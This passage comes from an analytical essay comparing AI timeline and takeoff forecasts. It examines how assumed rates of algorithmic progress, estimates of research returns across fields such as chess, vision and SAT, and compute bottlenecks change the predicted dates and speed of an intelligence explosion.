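Epoch AI's Direct Approach model has a similar structure but derives the requirement from scaling laws and uses newer data for the other inputs. *XPT forecasts on (some) Direct Approach model inputs* gives the model's median as 2036. The requirement and the growth rates both changed, so the 16-year gap from Cotra's 2052 can't be attributed to a better algorithmic rate.

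### Davidson's model and its recalculation

In 2023 Tom Davidson extended Cotra's framework to model AI systems taking over a growing share of research and speeding up progress. Astral Codex Ten reports that this moved the median forecast from 2053 to 2043.

Davidson derived the rate of algorithmic progress from research inputs, which initially grow by 18% a year plus population growth, instead of fixing it. Each doubling of inputs yields 1.25 doublings of efficiency. Efficiency therefore grows by about 25% a year and doubles roughly every three years, which is as slow as Cotra's rate.

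John Crox updated the model in 2025 with newer figures from Epoch AI. Algorithms now improved 3-fold a year, close to the 8.4-month trend for language models, and physical compute grew 4- to 5-fold. Crox also lowered the compute requirement from 10³⁶ operations to 2 × 10³², because he judged that the AI systems of late 2024 could already automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks. The two changes had these effects on the date when AI could do all the tasks in the economy:

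| | Original requirement | Lower requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Original growth rates | 2040 | 2032 |
| Epoch AI's growth rates | Late 2034 | Late 2028 |

Astral Codex Ten argues that Cotra's forecast was too late mainly because of her estimate of the rate of algorithmic progress. On this view, correcting that estimate alone would have brought her forecast very close to current ones. Crox's results suggest that this rate matters less, at least in Davidson's model. Replacing all the growth rates moved the date by five or six years, while lowering the requirement moved it by eight.

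Algorithms also account for only part of the change in growth rates. Astral Codex Ten says effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year, when Cotra and Davidson had expected 3.6-fold. On a logarithmic scale, the change from 1.3-fold to 3-fold in algorithms explains 77% of that gap. It explains 53% if, as Crox says, actual growth was 12-fold and expected growth 2.5-fold. Crox's 2.5-fold fits Cotra's assumptions after 2025 better, because she assumed 1.9-fold growth in physical compute and 1.3-fold in algorithms, which multiply to about 2.5-fold. If Crox is right, taking the algorithmic rate from one historical domain accounts for perhaps three of the eleven years between 2040 and late 2028, which is a serious error.

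In a follow-up on readers' comments, Astral Codex Ten defends Cotra's choice by saying that she had only one study of algorithmic progress to use. But that study, by Hernandez and Brown, also included much faster rates for translation. Those rates came from so few systems that it was still reasonable to prefer the image classification record. Her decision to slow the rate further is harder to defend in hindsight, although even the unadjusted doubling time of 16 months implies that efficiency grows just 1.7-fold a year.

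The better remedy was a wider range. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, criticised the model for treating algorithmic efficiency as a single value instead of a distribution that changes over time. Using the later interval for vision, roughly 4 to 25 months, a 1,000-fold gap closes in 1.9 to 3.6 years if compute grows 5-fold a year, and in 3.3 to 21 years if compute is frozen.

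### Extrapolating task length

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, relies less on historical analogues. Its 2025 timelines model extends recent trends in AI progress, including growth in the time horizons that METR measures. One of its developers gave a 45% chance that horizons would grow faster than exponentially even before AI systems sped up research. In the model, as AI takes over more of the work, algorithmic progress speeds up from its present rate towards the rate expected with a superhuman programmer.

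These models also need a target. By early 2026, according to Astral Codex Ten, the group guessed that serious self-improvement would require a horizon of a few weeks to a few months. Going from three weeks to three months takes about two doublings, or nine months at the 131-day doubling time measured since 2023. Uncertainty about the target therefore matters less than in Cotra's model, where the requirement spanned 13 orders of magnitude.

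Forecasters need an analogue again if compute growth slows, because the horizon trend combines the effects of algorithms and compute, and they then have to separate the two. Redwood Research calculated in 2025 that, with horizons doubling every 170 days, AI would complete month-long tasks 80% of the time in about four years. Suppose compute had stopped growing at the start of that period, and each doubling of effective compute multiplies horizons by the same factor. The wait becomes 8.7 years with Tadepalli's software share of 46%, and 20 years with a share of 20%.

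### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had distrusted forecasts by analogy since at least 2005, argued that Cotra's whole method was unsound. He rejected its comparisons with biology and expected a change of approach that no rate of algorithmic progress could represent. Astral Codex Ten compares such a change to the one that made it possible to build aircraft between 1900 and 1920. Yudkowsky added that if current methods wouldn't succeed until the 2050s, researchers would probably find better ones before then.

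Cotra partly allowed for routes to transformative AI other than training one huge model. Epoch AI notes that she thought her model understated the chance of transformative AI at later dates, because researchers would probably have found other routes by then. On this reading, the date when training one huge model becomes affordable is a loose upper bound on the date of transformative AI by any route.

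Astral Codex Ten replies that, as of early 2026, no change of the kind Yudkowsky described had happened. Scaling laws had mostly held, and progress had been smooth enough to measure in effective compute. Reasoning models were a visible break in 2024, but Astral Codex Ten considers them too small a change to vindicate him. That judgement is disputable, since Epoch AI rates them as important as the Transformer on some benchmarks.

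Yudkowsky was right that Cotra's forecast was too late. His argument for dates before 2050 required only that existing methods would work sooner than Cotra thought or that new ones would replace them. So far the evidence favours the first possibility, and better inputs would therefore have corrected much of the error.

Yudkowsky's stronger point is that forecasters can easily choose inputs to suit the answer. Kokotajlo recalls changing each number in Cotra's spreadsheet to one he found more plausible and getting a median of about 2030. Yudkowsky replied that if the same method can produce 2030 or 2050, the forecaster may as well admit that intuition came first. Kokotajlo answered that working with the model had changed his intuitions, though he agreed that people tend to fit models to what they already believe. A pseudonymous critic, Nostalgebraist, similarly complained that the elaborate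 report depended on a few numbers, and that Cotra had spent the least time on the algorithmic one.

Neither criticism supplies a better rate, but both give forecasters a reason to publish the date that each plausible analogue implies, so that readers can see how much the forecast depends on the choice of analogue.

### When better algorithms need bigger computers

Compute growth and algorithmic progress are separate inputs in the table of waiting times. But some algorithmic gains depend on scale, and researchers need compute for experiments, so slower compute growth would probably slow algorithmic progress too.

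Take the 8-month doubling time and suppose that compute growth falls by half on a logarithmic scale, from 5-fold to 2.2-fold a year. The time needed to close a 1,000-fold gap depends on what happens to algorithms:

| Algorithmic progress | Time to close the gap |
|---|---|
| Unaffected | 3.7 years |
| Slows by a quarter | 4.4 years |
| Slows by half | 5.2 years |

Crox's scenarios use an assumption like the middle one. He assumed that algorithmic progress would slow at half the rate of growth in physical compute, because growth in the number of skilled researchers might also slow.

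If compute is frozen, the 6.6-year figure is probably too short. Closing the gap takes 10.8 years at Forethought's 13-month rate for fixed compute, compared with 5.8 years at its 7-month rate for growing compute. Using chess as the reference class, it takes 16 years at the 19-month rate between modern versions of Stockfish, or 35 years at the 3.5-year rate for the playing strength of 1995.

A forecast that assumes no further scaling but uses the fastest rate of algorithmic progress from a period of rapid scaling will usually give a date that is too early.

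## How the choice changes takeoff forecasts

Timeline models usually stop when AI can do the research that improves it, which is where takeoff begins. Grace guessed at the length of an intelligence explosion from past doubling times, but those come from years when people did the research. Once AI systems do it, better software also increases the number of researchers, so forecasters can no longer use a past rate to predict how long the next doubling will take. The length of that doubling depends on r, the number of doublings of software efficiency that each doubling of research effort brings. On a fixed stock of chips, progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if r is below 1. Estimates of r for the candidate fields fall on both sides of 1.

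### The Jones equation

Most estimates of r rely on an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe productivity in whole economies. Applied to software, it is:

growth rate of A = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ

A is software efficiency, I is research effort, and θ is a constant. The exponent β describes how much harder improvements become to find as A rises, with each doubling of A dividing its growth rate by 2^β. The exponent λ describes how much extra effort helps at any one time, and each doubling of I multiplies the growth rate of A by 2^λ. λ is normally below 1 because people working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work.

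In steady growth the two effects cancel out, which gives the returns to research:

r = λ ÷ β = growth rate of A ÷ growth rate of I

Now suppose that AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so I is proportional to A. Writing I as c × A, where c is a constant, gives:

growth rate of A = θ × c^λ × A^(λ − β)

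If λ is larger than β, which means r is above 1, the growth rate rises as software improves. Each doubling then takes less time than the one before. Because β equals λ ÷ r, the ratio between one doubling and the last is:

length of next doubling ÷ length of this doubling = 2^(λ × (1/r − 1))

Forecasters often shorten this to 2^(1/r − 1), which assumes that λ is 1, meaning that twice as many researchers do the same work in exactly half the time.

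Eth and Davidson give an example in which one AI researcher writes a paper a month. The first two papers double efficiency, so the same chips can then run two researchers. If each doubling needs three times as many papers as the last, the second needs six papers and takes three months. The third needs 18 papers and takes four researchers four and a half months, so progress is slowing. If each doubling instead needs 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the second needs three papers and takes a month and a half, and the third takes just over a month. The doublings then shorten so quickly that infinitely many would fit into eight months. The first case corresponds to an r of about 0.63, and the second to an r of about 1.7.

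Infinite progress is an artifact of the equation. Eth and Davidson expect r to fall as software approaches the best performance possible on a fixed amount of hardware, and to reach zero at that limit.

### Estimates by field

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho estimated r for five kinds of software and for the US economy in *Estimating Idea Production*:

| Field | Central estimate of r | 90% range | Output growth ÷ input growth |
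|---|---|---|---|
| US economy | 0.25 (0.32 in an earlier study) | Not comparable | 0.27 |
| Chess | 0.83 | 0.58–1.07 | 2.4 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | 0.2–3.1 | 1.5 |
| Vision | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 | 1.45 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.6 | 0.5–3.7 | 1.7 |
| SAT | 3.5 | 1.3–6.9 | 4.2 |

The chess range comes from a standard error of 0.15. The last column shows results from the quick method, which divides one growth rate by the other and is reliable only under certain conditions.

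To see what the estimates imply, suppose the first doubling after automation takes one month. Eth and Davidson consider this plausible, because they put the current doubling time at about six months and expect AI researchers to cut it to one or two. The shortened formula gives these results for three of the fields:

| | Chess (r = 0.83) | Vision (r = 1.4) | SAT (r = 3.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each doubling compared with the last | 15% longer | 18% shorter | 39% shorter |
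| Second doubling | 35 days | 25 days | 18 days |
| Fifth doubling | 53 days | 14 days | 4 days |
| Tenth doubling | 108 days | 5 days | 8 hours |
| Time for all ten (about 1,000-fold) | 21 months | 4.8 months | 2.5 months |

The starting point is the same in each column, so the choice of field alone determines whether progress slows or accelerates. With the US economy's value of 0.25, the second doubling would take eight months and the third more than five years.

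Progress can still be fast when r is below 1. With the chess value, efficiency rises about 160-fold in the first year. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) treats a 1,000-fold increase in effective compute as three years of progress at recent rates. On that scale, even the chess scenario is faster than today's progress, at least until the doublings have lengthened considerably.

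The shortened formula also exaggerates the contrast between fields. Forethought keeps the exponent and sets it at 0.3, so doubling the number of AI researchers speeds up progress by only 23%. Ten doublings then take 12 months for chess, 7.8 for vision and 5.6 for SAT. The field still determines the direction of change, but the slowest takes only about twice as long as the fastest, instead of eight times as long.

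### How much data each estimate uses

For chess, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho had data on the strength of successive Stockfish versions and a daily count of the tests that developers ran. This let them estimate λ and β separately, at 0.39 and 0.48, and check whether effort had any measurable effect. A model that assumed no effect fit the data significantly worse (p = 0.004) and predicted the last fifth of the data slightly less well. But they could not rule out the reverse influence, in which developers run more tests when the engine looks easy to improve.

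Chess also shows why estimating r by dividing growth rates is risky. Efficiency grew 55% a year and tests per day grew 23%, which gives an r of 2.4, almost three times the fitted value of 0.83. This method attributes all progress to the growth in effort, but when λ is small, progress would have continued at much the same pace for a long time with constant effort. With an r of 0.83, 23% growth in tests can sustain only about 19% growth in efficiency, so if the fitted model is right, Stockfish was improving faster than its testing effort could support in the long run.

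The evidence for the US figures is weaker than one would expect from such a long record. Productivity and the number of researchers rose almost in step from 1948 to 2014, which makes their effects very hard to separate. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho could not reject the possibility that the number of researchers had no influence on productivity (p = 0.13). A forecaster who uses 0.25 as a cautious estimate for AI therefore needs to justify it on other grounds.

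The estimate for each remaining field combined one average rate of progress and a count of published authors with a very broad starting assumption, which gave r a 90% chance of lying between 0.03 and 37. For vision, the single observation narrowed this range to 0.8–2.4. The true uncertainty is wider, because one observation can't show whether the equation fits the field.

The quick estimate for vision also depends heavily on the single rate it uses. It is 1.45 with the 9-month doubling time from fitted curves, but switching to the 16-month doubling time from retrained networks lowers it to about 0.82, almost exactly the fitted value for chess. A forecaster who chooses vision can therefore get either result, depending on which vision study the rate comes from.

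SAT's high value has a different weakness. It assumes that solvers doubled in efficiency every two years, but hardware measurements by Koch and colleagues suggest a doubling time of 46 to 55 months. Correcting this cuts the quick estimate from 4.2 to about 2. Even 2 reflects slow growth in the number of SAT authors rather than unusually fast progress. The growth figures imply that this number rose by only 8 or 9% a year, and r is the rate of progress divided by that growth rate.

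### Why Epoch favours chess and Forethought favours vision

Epoch AI gives the most weight to chess because its data are by far the best. It describes the result as weak evidence against a takeoff driven by software alone, if AI research resembles work on chess engines. The estimate of r is close to the threshold of 1, and with a standard error of 0.15, there is roughly a one-in-eight chance that r is above 1.

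Chess also fits the equation because Stockfish's figures measure inference efficiency, which is the kind the equation uses. The estimates for vision and reinforcement learning cover training compute and practice samples, and Epoch AI warns that an r of 1 is not an exact dividing line for them.

Eth and Davidson accept that vision measures training efficiency but consider it more relevant to frontier AI than chess, solvers or sample efficiency. They argue that developers can use training savings to build more capable models, which would do more and better research. They also mention an internal Epoch AI analysis that suggested r is at least as high for language models. The language estimate of 1.89 in Tadepalli's collection is consistent with this.

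Eth and Davidson also give a rough estimate of r for algorithms in general. Sherry and Thompson's median algorithm family improved by 28% a year, while US programming jobs and computer science degrees grew by about 7% a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of about 4, which Eth and Davidson advise treating with great caution. This estimate applies to problems of size one billion. The median rates are slower at sizes of one million and one thousand, and would give an r of about 2 and 0.9 respectively.

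From these figures they estimate that r is between about 1 and 4. They allow up to a doubling of r for improvements such as fine-tuning and faster inference, which multiply the gains from better training. New capabilities might double it again. They then lower the range to between 0.5 and 2 for fixed hardware, because the historical gains came while researchers had more compute every year. The middle of the final range is 1 on a logarithmic scale. They nevertheless conclude that acceleration is "at least decently likely".

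Forethought's follow-up, published in August 2025, sets out the adjustments one at a time:

| Adjustment | Resulting r |
|---|---|
| Vision estimate | 1.4 |
| Training savings also make models more capable (×2) | 2.8 |
| Gains from fine-tuning, prompting and similar methods (×1.45) | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers can't move to larger hardware (×9/16) | 1.7 |
| Returns decline before full automation (−0.5) | 1.2 |

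The factor of two in the second row is a compromise between small machine learning experiments, which suggest 1.7, and studies of human productivity, which suggest 2.5. The factor of 9/16 comes from the two vision studies. Forethought uses the difference between their results to measure how much progress depended on moving to larger hardware, although the studies also differ in which networks they chose and how they measured compute.

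The adjustments nearly cancel out, and most of them are larger than the difference between 1.2 and 1. Forethought uses a range of 0.4 to 3.6 to reflect the uncertainty in these adjustments. Its estimate of a roughly 60% chance of acceleration follows almost directly from that range, since 58% of it lies above 1 on a logarithmic scale.

Forethought then simulates takeoff with this range, an initial speed-up of 2- to 32-fold, and 6 to 16 orders of magnitude of possible improvement before software reaches its limits. The simulations give about a 60% chance that more than three years of progress happen in less than one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years do. Forethought puts little faith in the exact numbers, but the simulations are still useful for seeing that r is only one of several inputs. For example, doubling the initial speed-up makes the whole takeoff twice as fast.

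### Ideas from other fields

An estimate of r can only be as accurate as its measure of effort, and a count of authors in one field leaves out the work behind ideas borrowed from other fields.

The direction of the error depends on how fast the uncounted effort grew. *Estimating Idea Production* notes that when a field is new, a narrow count often grows much faster than a broad one because it starts from a small base. Deep learning for vision was new in 2012, and the growth figures imply that the number of authors nearly doubled each year. A broader count would probably have grown more slowly, making r higher. SAT solving is an old field with a slowly growing community, and if its researchers used ideas from faster-growing fields, its true r is lower.

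In one calculation, Ho and Whitfill used OpenAI's growth from 2022 to 2025 instead of author counts. Compute spending grew by 1.3 log points a year and staff by 0.85, while the efficiency of language models grew by about 1.1. They gave compute two thirds of the weight and estimated r at about 0.96. This measure has the opposite problem from a count of papers because it leaves out academic research that OpenAI used. They think academic effort grew more slowly, so including it would raise r.

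### Compute for experiments

The calculations so far measure research effort by the number of AI researchers. But those researchers would also have to test their ideas, and a fixed stock of chips would limit how many experiments they could run.

Whether this stops takeoff depends on how easily thinking can replace experiments, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is above 1, a laboratory can make up for scarce compute with more researchers. If σ is below 1, total research effort has a ceiling no matter how many researchers the laboratory adds. In that case, even SAT's r of 3.5 would not produce lasting acceleration. Ideas would have to become easier to find as software improved, which would mean a negative β.

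In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated σ from the budgets of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to salaries over those years. They measured how much the laboratories increased their compute per employee in response, and obtained a σ of 2.58, which means compute and researchers are good substitutes.

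They then assumed that useful experiments have to be nearly as large as the latest frontier model. As models grow, each useful experiment needs more compute, so its price rises even while computation gets cheaper. This version gave a σ of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that researchers are of no use without more experiments.

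Neither result is secure. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, and they assumed that every laboratory's research compute was always a third of its training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. That assumption holds the number of frontier-sized experiments constant, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. A different way of calculating compute prices lowers the first estimate from 2.58 to 0.89, just under the threshold.

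An intermediate case, σ = 1, is easier to combine with the historical estimates. Extra researchers always help, but only in proportion to their share of research. Ho and Whitfill put that share at about a third, so they divide r by three when compute is fixed. This lowers r for vision from 1.26, the estimate in Tadepalli's collection, to 0.42, and for language from 1.89 to 0.63. Under this assumption, chess, vision and language all imply a slowdown, so choosing among them no longer changes the direction of the forecast.

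Forethought also sets σ at 1 but gives researchers half the weight, and it reduces r for scarce experiments by only a quarter, from 4 to 3. If past compute for experiments grew as fast as the research workforce, that model implies halving r to 2. Starting from 2 instead of 3, the remaining adjustments give a final value of about 0.8 instead of 1.2. Forethought defends the smaller reduction by arguing that the number of frontier-sized experiments has not risen, so progress can't have depended on having more of them. This argument is reasonable, but it relies on the same idea that led Whitfill and Wu to their more pessimistic estimate.

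### Can AI researchers get around the limit?

Eth and Davidson argue that better software would reduce the compute each experiment needs. If a laptop could train a model as good as GPT-3, every researcher could run experiments of that size. This helps if the size of a useful experiment stays the same, but not if experiments have to grow with frontier models. In that case, better algorithms improve both equally, and the same chips can still run only the same number of frontier-sized experiments.

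They also expect AI researchers to learn more from small experiments. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. In Whitfill and Wu's model, a fixed ability to make such predictions multiplies the number of useful experiments once but leaves the ceiling in place. To keep raising the ceiling, AI researchers would have to become steadily better at predicting large-scale results from small tests, and nobody has shown whether they would.

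Better planning is a more modest remedy. Eth and Davidson suggest that abundant AI researchers could catch bugs before a run starts, stop unpromising runs early and concentrate on methods that need little compute, such as prompting. These changes would get more out of the same chips, but they seem more likely to increase the initial speed-up than to sustain acceleration through many doublings, because a laboratory can eliminate the same waste only once.

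Training time is a separate obstacle. A frontier training run takes months, which is too long if software is supposed to double every few days. Eth and Davidson reply that developers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. With a 30-fold gain, they could cut a run to a third of its length and still train a system with ten times as much effective compute. They conclude that retraining would delay acceleration without preventing it, and Forethought's simulations that account for retraining give much the same overall result.

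The chess record is of little use for forecasting progress when experiments are scarce. It measures effort by the number of tests per day, so the estimate of 0.83 describes the returns to more testing, and testing would stop growing if compute were fixed. Hippke's work with old engines suggests a further reduction in r, because efficiency improved more slowly at the playing strength of 1995 than between modern versions. If r fell in the same proportion, it would be about 0.4.

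These limits apply only when hardware is fixed. If AI also helps to expand the supply of chips, growth can accelerate with a much lower r. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho describe an economy that reinvests its output in more capital, where growth accelerates if r plus capital's exponent in production is greater than 1. With the chess value of r, an exponent above 0.17 would be enough. Epoch AI therefore thinks growth would probably accelerate if AI automates research while compute expands, even though it finds no strong evidence that software alone could drive the acceleration.

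### New evidence on returns

Ho and Whitfill think researchers have already learned most of what they can about takeoff from the historical records. Jones designed his equation for economies in which inputs and productivity grow by a few percent a year. Takeoff would increase research effort by orders of magnitude within a few years, and the equation places no limit on how much work can be done in parallel. With infinitely many researchers, it predicts infinite progress instantly, even though some experiments would have to finish before others could begin.

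One proposal is to run experiments that vary one input at a time. A laboratory could give researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and compare how much each group improves an algorithm. If groups with small budgets did nearly as well, that would suggest scarce compute is less of an obstacle to algorithmic progress. Another experiment would test whether methods that work in small training runs also work in large ones. The most informative version needs enough compute for a frontier training run, so only a few organisations could run it.

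Economists are also developing the theory. Cunningham and eight colleagues work through a series of simple models of how AI may accelerate AI research. In METR's *Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), two of the group say they want to know whether the rapid growth in capabilities of the past five years will speed up.

The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes some direct evidence on language models from METR's study of the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Contributors made training 33 times as fast in 82 steps. Interviews with two of the most active contributors and estimates by an AI model both suggested that a 1% speed-up took roughly 16 hours of work, though METR considers the figure very uncertain. At that rate, the whole improvement took about 5,600 hours.

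Researchers can't calculate r from the average effort per percentage point, because r depends on how that effort changed as the easier improvements ran out. If r were 1, each doubling of speed would have taken as much work as all the earlier doublings combined. With a dated record of hours spent, including the many hours spent on failed ideas, researchers could test whether this holds for a language model instead of relying on estimates from chess or vision.
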